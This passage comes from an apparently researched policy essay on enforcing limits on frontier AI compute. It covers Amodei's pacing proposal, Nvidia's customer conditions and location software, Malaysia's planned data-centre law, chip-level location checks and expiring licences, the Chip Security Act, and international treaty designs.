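Even if the accord contained a limit, it would do badly on the stability condition. It sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise the companies, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out. It also doesn't specify what an auditor must test. A company that ignored it would risk its reputation and perhaps an FTC case for deceiving the public, so *p* would be only a little below *c*. But the promises impose little burden, and several signatories already did some of what they promised. Barrett's theory predicts that a document like this would attract most of the leading developers.

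Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, proposes requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to compute caps and gives no figures for the thresholds, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He supports limits on China's remote access to data centres, which would involve cloud providers, but those limits would apply to Chinese customers, not to Anthropic or its American competitors.

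Cloud providers could check a limit on compute more easily than a limit on capability. A provider can count the chips a customer rents, but its records don't show how capable the customer's model is, or whether the model is helping to design its successor. It could still cut off the chips if a regulator told it to. Providers could also check part of a pause, since a laboratory that claimed to have stopped all large training runs could let them confirm this from their logs. That would work for Anthropic and OpenAI, which rent most of their compute, but not for Google.

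In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose making far more use of providers. Their "Compute Pause Button" would combine caps on FLOP with chip registers, customer checks and production quotas. They prefer compute thresholds because regulators can count FLOP, whereas model tests can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. They concede that better training methods will let developers do more with the same compute, so an expert panel would have to keep revising the limit. In an agreement between rivals, each revision would give a reluctant party another chance to bargain or leave.

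For capability limits, detection would depend mainly on the embedded evaluators. Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to admit them, but *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the companies haven't given them the same access as employees, partly to protect trade secrets. The American Conservative says that Anthropic is paying one evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. If so, this raises the same concern as in Gujarat, where the factories paid their auditors.

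Anthropic has also shown some restraint without an agreement. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to build later ones, though Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that this is much shorter than the waiting period Amodei wants in law.

Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google had not promised to slow down, and it had presumably trained those models earlier, so the releases don't show that a slowdown agreement would fail. They do show that a company that slows down alone can fall behind its rivals. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

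An agreement that included China looks further off. President Xi dismissed Amodei's September proposal as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that it may be better to start with American regulation and extend it abroad later. They expect a slower American frontier to slow Chinese developers too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. If they are right, the United States would lose less of its lead than opponents of an American limit fear, and American companies would have less reason to abandon the limit.

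## What could enforce a limit if providers did not?

A provider that ignores a limit still needs chips from a supplier, a site with electricity in some country, and chips that keep working after delivery. The supplier, the host government and whoever controls the chips' software could each enforce the limit without the provider's cooperation, and states could agree to enforce it through all three. Little of this has a track record. Nvidia's conditions on its buyers are a few months old, and the evidence on treaties comes entirely from proposals.

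### The chip supplier

Nvidia already tries to control who uses its chips after it has sold them. It has reportedly told operators that 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. It has also indicated that it won't sell to customers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*, which relays a CNBC report. These may be two descriptions of one rule. Nvidia has published no written version, and its sales staff reportedly passed on the 51 per cent condition by word of mouth, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026).

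The result would depend on whether the 51 per cent refers to revenue or chips. TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* describes it as a share of revenue. An operator that rents 40 per cent of its chips to Chinese companies at double the usual price gets 57 per cent of its revenue from them, so it would pass a test based on chips but fail one based on revenue.

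Neither test caps the amount of compute. An operator that wants to rent another 10,000 chips to Chinese companies can comply by renting about 10,400 to other customers. An operator with 20,000 B300s could rent 9,800 of them to Chinese companies, about 44 times what the BIS rule allows without a licence. The condition is much harder to meet for a small operator whose customers are nearly all Chinese.

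A supplier can put pressure on a provider that would never cooperate voluntarily, but the supplier then faces the intermediary problem itself. Like any supplier under the BIS rule, Nvidia has to find out who its customers' customers are without seeing the rental contracts, and it often doesn't sell to the data centre directly. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a supply chain in which some buyers get their chips from server builders such as Dell and others from resellers, many of them small firms around the world. Nvidia isn't liable for what a reseller does unless it knows of a plan to divert the chips.

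Nvidia has the same conflict of interest as a provider, because it loses a sale whenever it refuses a customer. Shortly before the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company had studied Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Even an accurate count would not have shown who was renting them. In another case, Bloomberg found Nvidia Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre. The server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it had shipped the machines to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*.

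Diverting chips to China is very profitable. TechRadar reports that a rack of B300s costs about $600,000 on the international market and sold for about $2.8 million in China in October. Nvidia has responded by cutting the number of Asian companies allowed to buy its AI chips by more than half this year. The Financial Times found that Chinese companies relied more on foreign clouds as smuggling fell, according to 오's Korean article *엔비디아, 데이터센터 협력사에 "中 고객 의존도 49% 밑으로 낮춰라"*. Closing one route may send customers to the other, which is presumably why Nvidia is now restricting both.

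Competition from other chipmakers reduces the share of AI compute that Nvidia could limit. Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan estimates that Nvidia's share of future compute agreements with leading AI developers has fallen to 39 per cent, from more than 80 per cent in 2023–2025, according to NDTV Profit. A limit that only Nvidia enforced would miss most of the compute those developers are now arranging. The US government could order AMD, Google and Amazon to enforce the limit too, but it has no such power over Huawei. Beijing has also banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres in China, which guarantees Chinese chipmakers some buyers.

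Nvidia, which has an obvious interest in saying so, has warned that if the world's clouds turn to foreign-made chips, the AI built on them will be foreign too (Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*). But an analyst at RHB Investment Bank also thinks cloud providers in Malaysia may start buying from several suppliers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026). The threat of switching suppliers is weak for now because Huawei produces few chips.

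### The host state

A host government can send inspectors into a data centre or cut off its electricity, which no supplier can do. But it needs to know what is inside. Malaysia has most of the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and its government does not know what its data centres contain.

Malaysia is considering a law on data centres, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). On 12 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the law would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. He also wanted to know the operators and hyperscalers behind each site, according to the Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), which cites the state news agency Bernama. Malaysia had approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 were operating. The Jakarta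 Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that the Digital Ministry expects to put its data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027. Malaysia's existing controls, from July 2025, cover American AI chips leaving or passing through the country.

The planned disclosure would cover only GPUs subject to US export controls. That seems to leave out chips made without American technology, so a provider that switched to them could avoid both the Malaysian register and the American rule.

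Reports on power use can expose a large lie about how many chips a site has, but not a small one. According to the SemiAnalysis figures used earlier, 50 megawatts is enough for about 24,000 GB300 chips, or roughly 2 kilowatts each. If a site declares 5,000 of them and draws 50 megawatts, the government can ask what is using the other 40, though it might be ordinary servers. The 223 B300s that exceed the BIS threshold would draw less than half a megawatt, which nobody would notice at a 100-megawatt site. Tom's Hardware, quoted by The Vanguard USA, calls it "virtually impossible" to count chips from power use alone.

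Import records would be better evidence, but Malaysia doesn't have them. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," Johari told Parliament on 1 December, when he asked the United States for a list of buyers (The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*). His ministry also had no details of operators' Chinese customers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star that operators had never had to disclose these details and that most had signed confidentiality agreements. Some operators only rent out space and power to companies that bring their own chips, and may not know who uses the computing capacity. Tan suggested a confidential reporting system.

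A host government may not want to investigate closely either. The Straits Times reported that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. On 12 November Johari said he could see no law under which to investigate Speedmatrix if it had bought its GPUs for its own data centres. Within a week Malaysia was investigating the company, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, but Johari still wanted to see shipping manifests before accusing anyone of re-exporting chips.

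Inspectors don't have to check every chip. If a fraction *q* of the declared chips is missing and inspectors look for *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If a tenth of the chips are missing, inspectors who check 30 serial numbers have a 96 per cent chance of discovering that some are gone. If only one in a hundred is missing, they need to check about 300 for a 95 per cent chance. They also need an accurate list of the chips that should be there. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS's records show how many chips exporters have shipped to a buyer over time, not how many are at a site today.

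Checking a sample of chips only works if inspectors can spot fakes. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme involved filling a facility with dummy servers carrying copied labels and serial numbers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. They recommend that inspectors check the identity of everyone they meet, examine the labels and test that the machines work. They also suggest picking chips at random and asking the owner to return them at short notice. An owner would find it hard to pass off a dummy this way, though nobody yet uses the method to verify export controls.

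### Checks built into the chip

A location check could show that chips had left their approved site without waiting for an inspector. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and replies. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the round-trip time *t* sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ (speed of light × *t*) / 2

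If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is no more than 300 kilometres away, so it could be in Johor. A chip in Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 25 milliseconds. The chip's owner can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but can't make it look nearer without extracting its key and using that key on a machine near Singapore.

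*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that several dozen servers would be enough for these checks and would cost less than $1 million over several years. Avellar and Grunewald think governments could introduce such checks within about a year, and rate them as highly effective once chips are running. The checks reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse.

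Nvidia has built part of such a system. In May 2026 it released Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for its data-centre chips, according to Converge Digest (2026). A small program that the operator installs on its servers reports the chips' condition, use and location. Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips can also prove cryptographically that they are genuine, but the older generation that includes the H100 cannot, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

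On 30 November Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence service for BIS audits (Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs*). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the service covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time and that Nvidia announced no penalties for refusing it. Even if all of those GPUs were B300s, they would be only 2 or 3 per cent of the world's AI compute. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start or exactly how it would verify locations. An operator could leave some machines out, although an auditor with Nvidia's sales records could ask where they were.

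Location checks are useful against smuggling but do almost nothing to prevent remote access, because a Chinese developer can rent a cluster in Johor while every chip stays where it should be.

Enforcing a limit on use would require the chip to count its own operations and report them in a way the owner can't falsify. The most ambitious version, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), would put each AI chip in a sealed box with a second processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. Al Ramiah and colleagues explain how these processors could attach a "receipt" to each intermediate result, so that an inspector could add up all the computation behind a finished model. This would solve the problem of work split among providers. But flexHEGs are still a concept and would need several years of research.

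A licence that expires is simpler. It gives the chip a budget of operations, and once the chip has used them up, it stops or slows down severely until an authority issues a new licence. An H100 at 40 per cent utilisation would use up a budget of 10^21 FLOP in 29 days. The authority could therefore stop a disobedient operator's chips within a month by declining to renew their licences, without having to find the data centre. This method could also cap a whole industry's compute, because nobody could compute more than the sum of the licences. It would not by itself limit the size of a single training run, since an operator could pool the budgets of 20,000 chips to train one model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

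Intel already sells processors with features that customers can unlock later through such a mechanism. Al Ramiah and colleagues think that AI chips could get expiring licences within a year through an update to their firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware. They rate this version's resistance to tampering as low, and a well-funded developer could tamper with it. A version built into the hardware would be harder to defeat but would take longer.

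They are less hopeful about fixing the number of chips that can communicate at high speed. DeepMind researchers showed in 2025 that large-scale training could work with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between groups of chips, so the restriction might not slow a developer down much.

The US Congress is close to requiring some kind of check on exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century. The package also included the AI Overwatch Act, which has its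 own provisions on remote access.

The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. Periodic audits at the buyer's site also count as a mechanism in the committee's text, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), so the requirement might not mean location tracking. ZDNet Korea reports that this version doesn't force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, and Eastland's sources say the text changed little afterwards. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that "periodic" inspections needn't be random, so operators could prepare for them. The Super Micro case suggests that her concern is justified.

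The Semiconductor Industry Association had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him it could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment. But Nvidia now requires its own location software, so it is hard to argue that basic location checks are infeasible.

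### Agreements between states

The published treaty designs combine these controls so that no single one has to work perfectly. One design is in the "pause button" paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues. The strictest is the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

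| Design | Limit | Providers | Inspectors | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | To be set by experts; the paper mentions 10^25 FLOP as a common starting point | Check who large customers are and what they use | Audit logs, supply records and large clusters | Count operations and stop at the limit |
| Scher and colleagues | No training above 10^24 FLOP; approval and monitoring from 10^22 | Keep chips in monitored facilities | Have continuous physical access to the chips | Take over some of the checking later |
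| *Keep the Future Human* | Agreed by the agency and its members, and lowered if necessary | Report computation to their government and the agency | Work for the international agency | Report use directly to the agency |

In the third design, the agency receives two reports on the same chips, one from the company that holds them and one from the hardware. To hide some of its use, the company would have to falsify both.

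MIRI's draft would also forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for needing approval, and five years to reach 10^24, the threshold for a ban. Someone with one small cluster could therefore evade the approval rule, but could not train a banned model in any useful time. The 757 H100s allowed under the BIS cap would reach 10^24 FLOP in 39 days. Some existing models were trained with more compute than MIRI's ban would allow. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

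To find the chips, the members would combine sales records, power data, and information from whistleblowers and their own intelligence agencies. The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, and each could verify the other's compliance independently. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because those methods would let developers do more with compute below the threshold. Inspectors would have to enforce that restriction through interviews and whistleblowers, since chip records can't reveal a researcher's ideas.

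Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If China joined but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They propose pressuring such countries through export controls and sanctions, and disrupting dangerous projects if necessary. They concede that the political will for an agreement does not exist.

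### Which controls survive a provider's refusal?

| Control | What it detects | Who can defeat it | Time to set up | If a major provider refuses | If a new provider appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supplier | Suspicious buyers, and barred customers that buyers disclose | A buyer that lies, a reseller, or a customer with rival chips | Already in use, in a basic form | Stops its new chips, unless it designs its own; leaves it the old ones | Works if it needs the same supplier |
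| Host state | Undeclared sites and missing chips | An operator that stages an inspection, or a government that prefers not to look | A year or more for a new law | Works if the state will enter the site or cut the power | Works only within that country |
| The chip | Chips in the wrong country; with counters, excessive use | An owner who can tamper with the chip, or a maker that leaves the control out | About a year for location checks or weak licences; several years for secure counters | Expiring licences still work; location checks only raise an alarm | Works if its chips have the control |
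| Agreement between states | Potentially all of these, plus secret projects found by intelligence agencies | A powerful state that leaves or hides a site | Probably years, with no negotiations under way | Works if its government enforces the agreement | Works in member states; elsewhere depends on export controls and sanctions |

The host government could stop a defiant provider's existing chips by cutting off the electricity, without entering the building. If chips needed a licence to run, they would stop when it expired, even if nobody knew where they were. Supplier conditions could only cut off future chips, while a government could use registers and location checks to find out where to act. Inspections and chip counters also work on compute that companies keep for their own use, which a rule on rentals misses.

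A new hardware requirement would not cover chips already in use, but those chips might soon be a small share of the world's compute. If the total stock tripled every year, as in Epoch's illustration, today's chips would make up only a ninth of it after two years. The delay matters more if dangerous models arrive in those two years.

The controls also depend on one another. Malaysia needs Nvidia's sales records to inspect properly, and Nvidia can't enter a building unless Malaysia opens it. A government that wanted results soon could start by giving inspectors the serial number of every controlled chip shipped to their country.

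### Security, sovereignty, cost and abuse

A mechanism that can stop a chip is also a target for attackers. Someone who stole the key that signs licences could forge them or, depending on the design, shut down other people's data centres. Nvidia has resisted proposals for tracking hardware, saying "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. It also stressed that its location software has no "kill switch", as Mujtaba notes in *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location*. That answers the concern for location checks, since a chip can report where it is without anyone being able to turn it off, but not for expiring licences, which work by turning chips off. For secure chip counters, Al Ramiah and colleagues propose open designs that every party can examine.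 Several governments could also share control of the licensing key, so that no single theft would be enough to use it.

Sovereignty is harder to protect. Malaysia's planned register covers whatever chips the United States chooses to control, and Malaysian ministers were still waiting for it to clarify the rules after they took effect. If American officials also controlled the licences, they could switch off computing in a country over an unrelated dispute. China would be very unlikely to accept that. A treaty that gave both countries inspectors and a share in the licensing would partly address the objection, but smaller countries would still have little say under MIRI's two-member council.

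The cheapest controls are also the narrowest. Location servers might cost under $1 million, while regular visits to data centres around the world need trained staff, whom BIS lacks. The administration has asked for $450 million for BIS in the 2027 financial year, but Avellar and Grunewald think that would still not be enough. They would let accredited private auditors do much of the work. They also argue that a check can be worthwhile even if some people evade it, as long as it makes evasion more expensive.

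Scher and colleagues acknowledge larger drawbacks, including losses to industry and financial markets, useful AI that nobody would build, and leaks of secrets through inspections. They also admit that their agreement could help authoritarian governments, though they think the present course is worse. Whether one agrees depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is. They consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable, and on that view, inspectors in every large data centre are a small burden. If the danger is much lower, it is harder to justify giving governments the power to decide who may compute.
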